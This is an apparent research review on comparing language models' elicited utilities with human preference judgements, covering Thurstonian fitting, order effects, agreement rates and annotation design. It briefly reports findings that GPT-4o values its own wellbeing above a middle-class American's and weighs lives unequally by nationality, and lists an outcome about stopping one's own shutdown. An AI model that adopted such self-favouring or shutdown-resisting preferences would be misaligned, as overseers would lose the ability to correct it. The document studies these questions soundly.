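# Checking a language model's elicited utilities against human preference judgements: agreement rates and human-to-human baselines

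## How a model's utilities are elicited, and what a human comparison adds

Researchers ask large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which of two things they would prefer, and use the answers to estimate a utility function for each model. This function assigns a number to each possible state of the world, with higher numbers for the states the model prefers. In decision theory, numbers that reproduce all of an agent's preferences exist if those preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two states, the agent prefers one or is indifferent, and transitive if an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Only the order of the numbers matters, because any rescaling that keeps the order reproduces the same preferences.

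One way to check a model's elicited utilities is to ask people the same questions and count how often they choose as the model does. What this check can add depends on how the utilities are elicited. Several later studies copy the procedure in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, February 2025). A revised version of the paper was published later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

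### The forced-choice question

In this field, an outcome is a short text describing a possible state of the world. Mazeika and colleagues assembled 500 of them. Some concern the respondent ("You receive a kayak", "You become a fry cook at McDonald's"), and others concern the wider world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid that devastates the Earth. The researchers show the model two outcomes, labelled Option A and Option B, and introduce them as observations about the state of the world. They then ask, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and instruct the model to reply with only "A" or "B".

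A forced-choice question shows two outcomes and requires the respondent to pick one, with no option to say "neither" or "it depends". To elicit a model's utilities, researchers ask it many of these questions and fit a number to each outcome so that the numbers reproduce the model's choices. The number fitted to an outcome is its elicited utility. Models sometimes reply without choosing, and researchers have to decide how to count those replies. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which repeated the elicitation on smaller sets of outcomes, counted each such reply as half a vote for each option, so a model that never chose an option on a question would count as evenly split on it.

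All of these answers are stated preferences, meaning the model reports what it would prefer and nothing happens as a result. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) contrasts them with revealed preferences, which are shown by the choices an agent makes when it believes the choices are real. The two can differ. A human comparison that uses the same questions also collects stated preferences, so the human and model answers are comparable in this respect.

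A model's output is partly random, so one answer is a poor measure. Mazeika and colleagues asked about each pair 20 times, ten with x as Option A and ten with y as Option A, at the default setting for randomness (a temperature of 1.0). The share of the 20 answers in which the model chose x estimates the probability that it chooses x.

In an invented example, a model chooses between a kayak and a horse 20 times. It picks the kayak in 9 of 10 answers when the kayak is Option A, and in 7 of 10 when the kayak is Option B. That is 16 of 20 answers, so the estimated probability that it picks the kayak is 0.80. This estimate is rough, since its standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20), or about 0.09, if the answers were independent draws. Mazeika and colleagues concede that 20 answers give only a coarse estimate for a single pair, but they found that asking more often barely changed the utilities.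 This is plausible, because each outcome appears in about 36 different pairs and the errors partly cancel.

### From answers to utilities

To turn these shares into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, a statistical model that gives each outcome a normally distributed utility and derives from it the probability of each choice. Outcome x has a utility U(x) with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), and the respondent picks x over y whenever the draw of U(x) comes out higher than the draw of U(y). If the two draws are independent, their difference is also normal, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). The probability that the difference is above zero is then

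P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The mean μ(x) serves as the elicited utility of x.

To match the observed probability of 0.80 for the kayak over the horse, the fraction inside the brackets should be about 0.84, because Φ(0.84) is 0.80. If both variances are 1, the denominator is √2 and the kayak's mean should be about 1.19 above the horse's. A fit over hundreds of outcomes will not give exactly that gap, because the kayak's mean also has to fit its comparisons with everything else. If the fitted gap is 1.0, the predicted probability is Φ(0.71), or 0.76. With variances of 4, the same gap would predict only 0.64. A later paper, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), fixes every variance at 1, so choice probabilities depend only on the gap between the means.

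Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs. Mazeika and colleagues queried 8,965 of them, about 7%, and used the answers to fit 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome. They chose the pairs adaptively. They first fitted the parameters to answers on randomly chosen pairs, then queried a batch of pairs whose fitted means were close and whose outcomes had appeared in few comparisons, and fitted again. The fitting data therefore contain more near-ties than a random sample of pairs would. With fewer outcomes, every pair can be queried. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) used 144 scenarios and queried all 10,296 pairs ten times each.

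Mazeika and colleagues measured fit by held-out accuracy. They set aside a random sample of pairs, fit the utilities without them, and counted how often the outcome with the higher utility was also the one the model chose more often. The kayak pair would count as a success because 0.76 and 0.80 are both above one half. GPT-4o's accuracy was 92.0%. As a control, they ran the procedure on a program that answered "A" or "B" at random, and its accuracy was 50.3%. They also measured average confidence, the share of answers that went to the more popular outcome in each pair, which was 90.3% for GPT-4o and 58.7% for the random program. The random program's figure is above 50% because twenty random answers seldom split ten to ten. Across the 23 models they tested, accuracy rose with general ability.

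Held-out accuracy measures only how often the utilities predict the winner, so they can score well while getting the probabilities wrong. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested the assumption of one utility per item more strictly. They had seven openly available models compare 50 items in each of four tasks, including a set of jokes and the Moral Machine dilemmas, which ask whom a runaway car should sacrifice. Suppose x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time. If every item has a single score plus the same kind of independent noise, x must beat z at least as often as x beats y, and at least as often as y beats z. In nearly all cases, the models' choices broke this rule by more than sampling noise could explain, even when the researchers held the prompt and the order fixed.

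How much this damages the Thurstonian fit depends on the kind of violation. A Thurstonian model that gives each outcome its own variance can itself produce violations of the rule. If x, y and z have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 5, x beats y 92% of the time but beats z only 65% of the time. A cycle is worse because no Thurstonian model can reproduce it. Such a model always predicts that the outcome with the higher mean will be chosen more often. In one example from Chawla and colleagues, a language model chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. Mazeika and colleagues found cycles in fewer than 1% of sampled triads for the largest models on their own 500 outcomes, so a single ranking looks like a fair summary there, and perhaps a poorer one for moral dilemmas.

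### Order effects and indifference

An order effect occurs when the model's answer depends on which outcome comes first. In the simplest case, the model replies "A" whichever outcome is labelled A. Mazeika and colleagues found that order effects become rarer as models grow but persist in the best ones they tested. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often leaned towards "A", while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned strongly towards "B".

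If a model always answers "A", averaging over both orders gives the pair a probability of 0.5, because the model picks x ten times and y ten times. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this behaviour as the model's way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't offer that as an answer. In their example, GPT-4o chooses between a car and a sum of money.

| Sum offered | Answer with the money as Option A | Answer with the car as Option A | What the model picked |
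|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | B | A | the car both times |
| $3,000 | A | A | whatever came first |
| $10,000 | A | B | the money both times |

The letter determines the answer only in the middle row, where the two outcomes are plausibly worth about the same to the respondent. The other evidence is that, across a wide range of models, utilities fitted to the averaged answers had markedly better held-out accuracy than utilities fitted without averaging.

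Both findings support the averaging, but they support the idea of a strategy less strongly. A constant bias towards the letter "A" would produce the same table, because the model would pick "A" whenever its preference between the car and the money was weaker than the bias, even if it wasn't exactly indifferent. The distinction matters little for a comparison with people. At a probability of 0.5 the model has made no choice that a person could agree with, so the researcher needs a rule for such pairs before counting agreements.

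### What a good fit leaves open

A high held-out accuracy means that the choices are coherent, in the sense that one ranking predicts most of them. It doesn't show whether anyone would share that ranking. If every answer a model gave were reversed, so that it preferred the asteroid to the kayak and higher poverty to lower, changing the sign of every mean would predict the reversed answers just as accurately, and GPT-4o, for example, would still score 92.0%.

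The striking claims in *Utility Engineering* are about which outcomes the model ranks higher. Mazeika and colleagues calculate from the elicited utilities that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and that it values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When the utility model fits the elicited preferences well, such results are less likely to be noise, but good fit doesn't show how far they depart from the answers people would give to the same questions.

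An orderly ranking also does not establish that the model took the question as the researchers meant it. The prompt presents observations, and whether an observation is good or bad news depends on what the respondent already believes. Mazeika and colleagues give the example of a model that already believes cancer has been cured and so assigns little utility to observing that it has. Their prompt does not specify a common set of prior beliefs, though they report that this causes little distortion in practice. It is also unclear who "you" is in an option such as "You receive a kayak." The model might answer for itself, for the user, or for an imagined person, and any of these readings could produce an orderly ranking.

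Mazeika and colleagues repeated the elicitation in seven languages, with altered spelling and punctuation, with different phrasings and option labels, and in the middle of long software-engineering tasks. The utilities correlated highly across the versions. That rules out an accident of wording, but a model could still have misread the question the same way each time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests understanding more directly, by checking whether a model assigns a higher utility to saving more members of the same religion, species or country than to saving fewer. A model that failed would plainly have missed the point of the question. But few pairs have such an obvious answer. For a pair like a kayak and a horse, the only check is what people say they prefer.

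*Utility Engineering* does not include a human comparison. The NeurIPS version states that "No human subjects were used", and when Mazeika and colleagues wanted citizens' views, they had a language model simulate the citizens.

### Asking people the same questions

To make the missing comparison, a researcher takes pairs of outcomes on which the model has a clear preference and shows them to human annotators, who must pick one outcome from each pair. The agreement rate is the share of compared judgements in which two respondents, here the model and a person, pick the same outcome. If 40 annotators each judge 50 pairs, and 1,400 of the 2,000 judgements match the model's choice, the agreement rate is 70%.

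A share of answers from a model and the same share from human annotators are different quantities. If a model answers "kayak" 16 times out of 20, the share reflects how much one respondent's answers vary, whereas 16 kayak answers from 20 annotators, each asked once, reflect differences between people, any of whom might be quite sure of their own choice.

An agreement rate of 70% is also hard to interpret without the human-to-human baseline, which is the rate at which two annotators agree on the same pairs. If the baseline is 72%, the model agrees with a person about as often as another person does. If it is 95%, people largely share a view of these outcomes, and the model often departs from it.

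*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) gives an example of this problem. Twenty-five people judged which personal profile in each of ten pairs was morally better. A judgement counted as agreement if it matched the profile that ten language models together had ranked higher. Across five of the pairs taken together, the agreement rate did not differ reliably from 50%. People may have been divided on each of those pairs, in which case any answer would have matched about half of them and the human-to-human baseline would be near 50%. Or they may have been nearly unanimous on each pair, agreeing with the models on some and disagreeing on others, in which case the baseline would be far higher.

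In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), which studies a different task, three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. A model trained on these judgements was right on 65.68% of held-out pairs. It was therefore wrong about a third of the time, but its score was about six points below the experts' agreement with one another. This comparison is loose because the experts' figure covers the whole collection and the model's covers only part of it. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison for preferences between states of the world. GPT-5.4 and a sample of Americans were given pairs of life stories, and the model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did.

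## Deciding what agreement with people is meant to show

A researcher could cite GPT-5.4's result on the life stories as evidence that the elicitation method works, that the model's values resemble people's, or that the model can stand in for human respondents. Testing these claims requires different pairs and sometimes different questions, so it helps to choose one claim before collecting answers.

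### Three claims an agreement rate might support

The most modest claim is that the method works, meaning that forced choices and a fitted utility function recover a sensible ordering of outcomes from the model. High agreement supports this claim, because a procedure that produced noise would match people only about half the time. Low agreement counts against it only on pairs with a clearly sensible answer. If the model prefers the horse and most people prefer the kayak, the method may have correctly measured a preference that most people don't share.

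Agreement can show that the model's values resemble people's only if the pairs cover outcomes on which values might differ. Suppose 5 of 100 pairs compare lives in one country with lives in another, the kind of comparison that made *Utility Engineering* alarming. If annotators were unanimous on all 100 pairs and the model disagreed with them on all 5 of these but no others, the agreement rate would still be 95%. Low agreement suggests different values if the measurement is sound, but some differences are harmless. For example, a language model has no use for a kayak, so its preferences about kayaks matter less than its preferences about poverty.

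A model used as a stand-in for survey respondents only needs to predict their answers, whether or not it has preferences of its own. Agreement well below the human-to-human baseline counts against this use, whatever the cause. High agreement is not enough to justify it, because a survey researcher usually wants to know how many people choose each option. Suppose people split 60 to 40 on every pair of outcomes and the model always picks the more popular one. It matches a randomly chosen person 60% of the time, while two people match each other only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The model's agreement rate exceeds the human-to-human baseline, but a survey of its answers would show none of the disagreement among people.

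### Two readings of every result

Low agreement may mean that the measurement failed and the researcher should repair the prompt or the fit. But the model's preferences may actually differ from people's, in which case the disagreement is the finding.

Some evidence suggests that a model's measured preferences depend heavily on the format of the question. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) presented the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown and the loss of memory between conversations, to eight models in five formats. One format was the forced choice from *Utility Engineering*. Another asked for an exchange rate between outcomes, and two raised the penalty attached to an option until the model stopped collecting points from it. Of the variance between models' rankings, 12.4% was common to all the formats and 87.6% depended on the format. In simulated data with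 no format effect, the format's share exceeded 36.5% only one time in twenty. Hung estimates that measuring these rankings with a reliability of 0.80 would take about 38 formats.

The estimate is based on five models, because three others gave too few usable answers. All the outcomes concerned the model's own situation. The estimate also leaves out whatever the models have in common, which may account for much of their agreement with people. Even so, a researcher who finds that one model agrees with people more than another does shouldn't assume that the order would stay the same in a different format.

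High agreement is ambiguous because a language model may have learned from human writing to give the answer a typical person would give, without that answer affecting anything else it does. One critic of *Utility Engineering* suggested that the elicited preferences could be the model's prediction of what the median person in its training data would prefer. Such a model might be a good stand-in for respondents, but its agreement with them would be weak evidence of how it would act.

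### Controls that help to separate the readings

The simplest control is a set of pairs on which people almost all agree, such as a choice between a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid that devastates the Earth. If 95% of annotators choose the fall in poverty and the model chooses the asteroid, it has probably misread the question, particularly if it gets many such pairs wrong. If it gets nearly all of them right but disagrees with people on other pairs, a general measurement failure is much less likely. Success on these pairs is still weak evidence about the model's values, because respondents with very different values would also agree on them.

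The model's direct choices on these pairs and the order of its elicited utilities are both worth checking, because they can differ. A critic who reran the code for *Utility Engineering* found that the fit sometimes placed receiving $600,000 above receiving $800,000, although in the critic's experience the models answered such questions correctly when asked directly. The error came from the fit, which had inferred the order of the two sums from comparisons with other outcomes.

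Another control is to ask the model both which outcome it prefers and which outcome a person would choose. The second question should describe the same population as the annotators, such as adults living in the United States. Each answer can either match the annotators' choice or not, which gives four patterns.

| Model's own choice | Model's prediction | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| matches people | matches people | The model knows what people prefer, and its own answer may be a preference or a copy of the prediction. |
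| differs | matches people | The model understood the outcomes, so its stated preference probably does differ. |
| differs | differs | The model may have misread the outcomes, or it may know little about these people. |
| matches people | differs | The prediction question may be faulty, or the model may have a mistaken picture of people. |

If the model predicts people's choices well but chooses differently itself, misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the low agreement. It is still possible, though, because the model might take "you" to mean an AI system in one question and a person in the other.

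When both answers match people's, the researcher still has to distinguish a preference from an imitation. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) describes an experiment that could be adapted for this. The researchers told two language models about Tenits and Tanas, invented currencies that exchange one for one but that people supposedly treat differently. The only evidence they gave was of the form "people were found to prefer 28 Tanas over 26 Tenits", which doesn't show that people value Tanas more, because 28 is more than 26. The models then made their own choices, with the safe option paying out in one currency or the other. A model that favoured Tanas would be copying a pattern in the description, since it had no reason to value them more. Researchers comparing a model with people could also invent outcomes, tell the model which one people prefer, and check whether it then states the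 same preference.

The most demanding control is to run the same elicitation on people and test how well a utility function fits their choices. If utility functions predict each person's held-out choices about as well as they predict the model's, the method works on respondents who certainly have preferences, and low agreement between the model and people is more likely to reflect a real difference. If they fit people poorly, people's forced choices are a weak standard for judging the model.

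Researchers should fit a separate utility function to each person's preferences, because a group's majority preferences can be incoherent even when every member's are coherent. Suppose one person ranks three outcomes x, y, z, another ranks them y, z, x, and a third ranks them z, x, y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. No utility function can reproduce those majorities, although each person's ranking can be fitted exactly by its own function. Fitting people separately limits how many outcomes a study can include, since even 20 outcomes make 190 pairs for each person to judge.

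The psychological literature suggests that people would do reasonably well on this test. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) summarises that literature as showing that people do report intransitive preferences, but mostly among items of nearly equal utility, and that gross violations are rare once the analysis allows for noise in the answers.

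Ford and colleagues gave six language models a stricter test, in which their answers had to agree in dollars as well as in order. They gave each model a description of a user's preferences and asked for the most the user would pay for an item. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make the user indifferent between it and another. In an invented example, the user would pay up to $400 for a flight priced at $300, and up to $500 for a second flight priced at $350. The user would gain $100 from the first and $150 from the second, so the second could cost $50 more before the user became indifferent. A consistent model would also answer $50 when asked directly for the price change.

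All six models failed. Depending on the model, the direct and derived answers differed by more than sampling noise in 42% to 88% of comparisons and clearly favoured opposite offers in 2% to 13%. Even the best-fitting utility function had typical errors of 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels.

These results are compatible with the high held-out accuracy in *Utility Engineering*, which depends only on which outcome a model prefers. The models were also answering on behalf of a user rather than themselves. The results matter most when models stand in for people. Ford and colleagues had no human participants, and they note that people's stated willingness to pay also shifts with the framing of the question. They propose running the same protocol on people, because the useful question is whether the models are less consistent than the people whose judgements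 they replace.

### Forced answers to odd hypotheticals

Human annotators may find the forced-choice question as strange as a model might. When *Utility Engineering* appeared, critics in an online discussion objected that a person given its prompt might think the premise flawed or want neither outcome, and pick one only because the question required it. They argued that this answer would have almost no connection to what the person would do in a real choice, and they expected the same of language models.

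The paper's first author replied that economists often use forced choices, and that the statistical model correctly treats indifference as an even split. This addresses respondents who have no preference, but not those who reject the question and answer it by some consistent rule, because their answers would also produce an orderly ranking. Another participant thought that answers unconnected to real choices would not be so coherent. A critic replied that they might be coherent only within this narrow setup, and added that economists' questionnaires attract the same complaint.

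The first author also defended hypothetical preferences as a subject of study. If someone says they hate people from a certain country, most of us would worry without needing evidence that they would hurt anyone. The first author also argued that what a language model says is effectively what it does. *Utility Engineering* had included open-ended questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and had checked whether the model chose the painting with the highest elicited utility. A critic answered that the question was plainly hypothetical, since no painting was in danger. A match between the two answers is useful evidence of consistency across question formats, but it isn't evidence about a decision with consequences.

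The same critic gave an example of how much a model's answer can depend on its interpretation of the question. Asked whether it would prefer that one person be saved from a terminal illness or that "you" receive $30, GPT-4o mini chose the money 68% of the time. Its explanation suggested that it was picking the more welcome piece of news, and had not interpreted choosing the money as letting the person die. When the critic spelled out in each option what would happen to both the person and the money, the model chose to save the person more than 99.9% of the time. The first author could not reproduce the original answer, and the model sometimes favoured the money and sometimes the life in the critic's own reruns, so the exact figure of 68% deserves little weight.

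The rewording also weakened the paper's most striking results. In the critic's reruns, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between the lives of people of different religions and nationalities. The first author responded that the original prompt was meant to ask about news, that the new wording described different states of the world, and that the paper should have made this clearer. Annotators could also misread the prompt in either direction. A researcher comparing values would do well to give both people and models the explicit wording, at least for pairs that involve lives.

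Asking about beliefs separately would help with the same problem. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues elicit a model's choice along with its probabilities for the unknown facts in the decision, then estimate how bad each outcome would have to be for that choice to be the best one. Knowing the probabilities makes it less likely that a surprising belief will be mistaken for a surprising preference.

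The objection still applies to both people and models. If both treat the pairs as a quiz, a high agreement rate shows that the model answers quizzes as people do. That may be enough to simulate a survey, but a claim about values needs some evidence from behaviour.

### Whether stated preferences predict behaviour

In some settings, a model's stated preferences match its choices. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) asked three of Anthropic's Claude models what they would most like to talk about. They then let each model explore a text-based environment with four rooms of letters. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism. Claude Opus 4 went to its favourite topics first in nine of ten free exploration sessions. On average, 42% of the letters it read were on those topics, compared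 with the 25% expected if it had no preference among the rooms.

The match was closer in some models and conditions than in others. In a separate experiment, the models' answers to a wellbeing questionnaire varied with changes that should have been irrelevant, such as an instruction to put a flower after every word. The letters were also as fictional as any hypothetical outcome, and a model playing a character with certain interests would both state those interests and read about them.

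*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman) reports a much less favourable result. Seven models were told they were competing to write the best essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation, and a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. The outcome came from either the top or bottom third of the model's own elicited utilities. A panel of language models, which did not know the outcomes, preferred the work written for the high-utility outcome 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Larger gaps in utility made no detectable difference, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives did not improve the work.

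The models had room to improve, since a direct instruction to try harder produced the better text 76.8% of the time. They also responded to some outcomes. When the sponsor would fund something plainly harmful, the panel preferred their work to work with no outcome attached only 40.5% of the time. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences elicited by forced choice don't act as incentives. But the study had no human participants, and it's not obvious that people would write a noticeably better translation because a stranger had promised to fund a policy they liked. Without that comparison, the result is weaker evidence that the models differ from people, though it is still strong evidence about the models.

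How well a model's preferences predict its behaviour seems to depend on the kind of behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman, summarising earlier work, report that *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' donation advice and refusals followed their stated preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) compared fitted utilities and self-reports with models' later behaviour, including whether they end an unpleasant conversation when they can, and found that these measures agree more closely in more capable models. That trend is a reason to repeat the incentive experiment on the stronger models that Zhou and Ackerman left out because of cost.

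Even a model's choices only partly match its elicited preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to elicitation answers to predict how models would choose in the final round of economic games, where there is no later round to plan for. The predictions differed from the observed outcomes most consistently on the model's own payoff. So if a model agrees with people about which outcomes are better, its advice may well reflect that agreement, but there is little reason yet to expect the model to work harder for those outcomes.

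## Designing the annotation task: pairs, wording and annotators

When a researcher tests whether a model's values resemble those of American adults, the agreement rate depends on which pairs the annotators see, what the question asks, which answers they can give and who they are. Any of these choices can change the rate by ten percentage points or more, even if the model stays the same.

### Which pairs to show

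The pairs from the elicitation are convenient to reuse because the model has already answered them, but they are a poor sample. The adaptive search favours near-ties, which lower agreement.

If every annotator had exactly the model's utilities, each with a variance of 1, they would pick the higher of two outcomes 0.2 apart only 56% of the time, because Φ(0.2/√2) is 0.56. For outcomes 2 apart, they would pick the higher one 92% of the time. A study that used only the close pairs would therefore report near-chance agreement between respondents with identical values. The human-to-human baseline would also fall, from 86% on the wide pairs to 51% on the close ones. Comparing the two rates would still be fair, but with only close pairs it would barely distinguish a model that shares people's values from one that answers at random.

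Wide gaps raise the baseline in real data as well. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people and a language model judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. The researchers then replaced one of the annotators with the model. In 84.1% of comparisons, the model agreed with the remaining annotators at least as often as the person it replaced. The model did slightly worse by this measure on pairs with a large gap in score, because people agreed with each other more on those pairs, which made the baseline harder to match.

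A random sample of all possible pairs avoids the bias towards near-ties and gives an agreement rate for a typical pair from the list. It is better still to keep these pairs out of the fit, as Mazeika and colleagues did for their accuracy test. Annotators' choices can then be compared both with the model's direct answers and with utilities that were not fitted to those pairs. But when a list includes both "You receive $10" and a devastating asteroid, random sampling produces many easy pairs and few that involve contested values.

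A stratified sample deals with this by dividing the pairs into groups and drawing a fixed number from each. Utility gap and subject are both sensible bases for the groups. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities predicted 98.6% of held-out choices about religion but 92.1% of those about policy. People's agreement with each other also varies by subject. In *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had four people judge each of 1,752 pairs of chatbot replies and counted how often one person matched the most common answer of the other three. The rate was 59.5% for open questions and 74.3% for reasoning about numbers.

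An overall agreement rate from a stratified sample needs to weight each group by its share of all possible pairs. Suppose pairs about human lives make up 2% of all possible pairs but 20% of the sample, and agreement is 60% on those pairs and 90% on the rest. The plain average is 84%, which is the agreement rate within the sample. The weighted average is 89%, which estimates the rate across all possible pairs.

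### Whose preference the question asks for

Some outcomes on Mazeika and colleagues' list mean different things for a person and a language model. "You receive a kayak" describes a gift for a person who lives by a lake, but it makes almost no sense for a model with no body. Translating legal documents for three hours is tedious for most annotators but ordinary work for a model. "You stop an attempt to shut you down" has no clear meaning for a person. The designer therefore has to decide what the annotators should judge, and there are three reasonable options.

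The question can ask for the annotator's own preference. Abdel Haq and colleagues did this with life stories, asking respondents which life they would prefer to have. This wording suits a study of whether a model can stand in for survey respondents, because survey respondents report what they want. It also suits claims about selfishness. A model's preference for its own wellbeing over a stranger's should be compared with how much annotators favour themselves over a stranger, so "you" should mean whoever is answering. For most personal outcomes, however, a model can only answer by imagining a person, and agreement then shows that it imagines people accurately.

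Another option is to ask which outcome would make the world better. The designer rewrites the kayak outcome as "An adult living in the United States receives a kayak", so that the annotator and the model judge the same event. *UtilityBench* (2026) includes an impersonal comparison of this kind, in which 25 people and a set of language models judged how serious the consequences were in 1,500 records. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.71, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This option suits a study of values, but people's answers may be more high-minded than their preferences. Someone can sincerely say that a fall in global poverty is better than a free apartment in New York and still want the apartment.

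The designer could also ask annotators to guess what the model prefers. The accuracy of their guesses shows whether its preferences would surprise people, which matters to anyone about to delegate a decision to the model. Accurate guesses are weak evidence of shared values, because an annotator who expects AI systems to be selfish may correctly predict a preference they find appalling.

The model has to answer the same question the designer chooses for the annotators. Utilities from the original prompt can't be reused because, although they are stable when only the phrasing changes, changing who gets the kayak changes the outcome.

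The instructions can also push annotators towards agreement. Lyu and colleagues gave their annotators a checklist of aspects to judge, which makes sense when some replies are better than others by an agreed standard. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, kept their instructions vague so that annotators would apply their own idea of quality. A comparison of values needs vaguer instructions like these. They should explain what the outcomes mean and how to answer, but not list what makes an outcome good, because otherwise the study would partly measure how closely annotators followed the list.

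### The unstated starting situation

Mazeika and colleagues list the lack of a shared starting situation as their first limitation, because it means utilities from different models are not perfectly comparable. Comparing a model with people has the same problem, since people make different assumptions than the model does and their own circumstances vary.

The value of several outcomes on the list depends heavily on the starting point. A 2% rise in interest rates by the Federal Reserve to combat inflation may be good or bad news, depending on how high inflation is, and a horse is worth less to someone who has no field. The date matters too, because a model's information about the present comes from training data that ends months or years before the annotators read the question. Mazeika and colleagues warn about this in another part of their work, where a model whose knowledge ended in December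 2023 simulated American politicians, whose views may have changed since then.

A short statement before each pair, such as "Exactly one of these events will happen, and everything else stays as it is," removes much of the ambiguity. Without the first half, respondents could treat the options as two pieces of news, either of which might be true. The second half is not enough when the model's information about the world is out of date, so for the interest-rate outcome, the statement should also give the current inflation and interest rates. If an outcome needs a whole paragraph of background, it is simpler to leave it out.

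The researcher can also measure how much the starting situation matters by asking the model a subset of pairs with and without a statement of that situation. If the statement reverses 20% of the model's choices, the model's different assumptions about the situation might explain a 15-point shortfall in agreement, but they can't if it reverses only 2%.

### Forced choices and ties

The elicitation forces the model to choose, but many annotation tasks let people call a tie. The rate of ties varies widely. Annotators in *HREF* called a tie in 4.9% of judgements. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), where people compared pairs of conversations, the rate was 22%. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a small study of chatbot answers, it was 41% (39 of 96 comparisons).

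The agreement rate can depend heavily on how ties are counted. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, the annotator had a preference in 57 comparisons, and 41 of these (72%) matched a language model's ranking. Counting every tie as a mismatch would lower the rate to 43%, while counting each as half a match would give 63% and counting each as a full match would give 83%. Dsouza and Kovatchev report a similar spread between two annotators, who gave the same answer on 59% of items but agreed on 81% if "no preference" counts as agreeing with any answer.

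Models and people also use the tie option at different rates. The two language models that judged conversations in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* called a tie on 0.6% and 7.4% of pairs. With ties included, the models agreed with people 59.0% of the time on average, and people agreed with each other 47.4% of the time. Removing ties raised these rates to 76.3% and 65.1%, so the models' lead hardly changed. Applying the same rule to both rates therefore matters more than choosing the ideal rule. Comparing the models' rate with ties (59.0%) to the human rate without them (65.1%) would reverse the conclusion.

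If annotators can call a tie, the researcher needs a matching rule for the model, which has to pick one option every time. The natural rule is to treat a near-even split as a tie. Suppose the model answers each pair 20 times and counts as tied if it picks x between 6 and 14 times. If an indifferent model's answers were independent coin flips, they would fall in that range 96% of the time. A model that always answers "A" would also count as tied, provided x is option A in half the trials. But so would a model with a real but moderate preference, which picks x 70% of the time, in 58% of cases. A narrower range would miss fewer moderate preferences but mistake more chance results for preferences.

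Making annotators choose and then asking how strong their preference is seems better than offering a tie. Annotators answer the same main question as the model, and the researcher can later check whether the result holds without the weak preferences. Dsouza and Kovatchev asked about strength, though they also allowed ties. Their annotators rated the preferred reply a little better in 44% of judgements and much better in 36%, so a strength question can separate many mild preferences from strong ones.

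The order of the options should vary between annotators, as it does between the model's answers. If half the annotators see each order, a general lean towards the first option cancels out in the pair's combined result. Choosing one position more often isn't enough to show such a lean. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators preferred the first reply in 43% of cases and the second in 37%, but the first replies also got slightly higher ratings when people judged each one separately, so they may have been better.

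### Choosing between pairs or rating each outcome

Annotators could instead rate each outcome on a scale, and the researcher could infer their choice in any pair from the two ratings. This is much faster, since 50 outcomes need 50 ratings but make 1,225 pairs.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares ratings with pairwise judgements. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting, five for each of three genres, rated 150 paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and brush technique. After a two-day break, the same experts compared the paintings in pairs. The researchers ranked the paintings by each expert's answers and correlated each ranking with the group's consensus.

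| Measure | Pairs | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation of an expert with the consensus, lowest to highest | 0.777 to 0.923 | 0.714 to 0.870 |
| Share of the same pairs on which all five experts agreed | 42.4% | 28.7% |
| Total working time | about 108 hours | about 7 hours |

People use rating scales differently. One expert's average rating was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of ratings at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. Pairwise comparisons avoid that problem, but personal habits still affected the answers. Some experts never called a tie, while one called ties in 25.7% of comparisons. Those who called more ties tended to agree less with the consensus.

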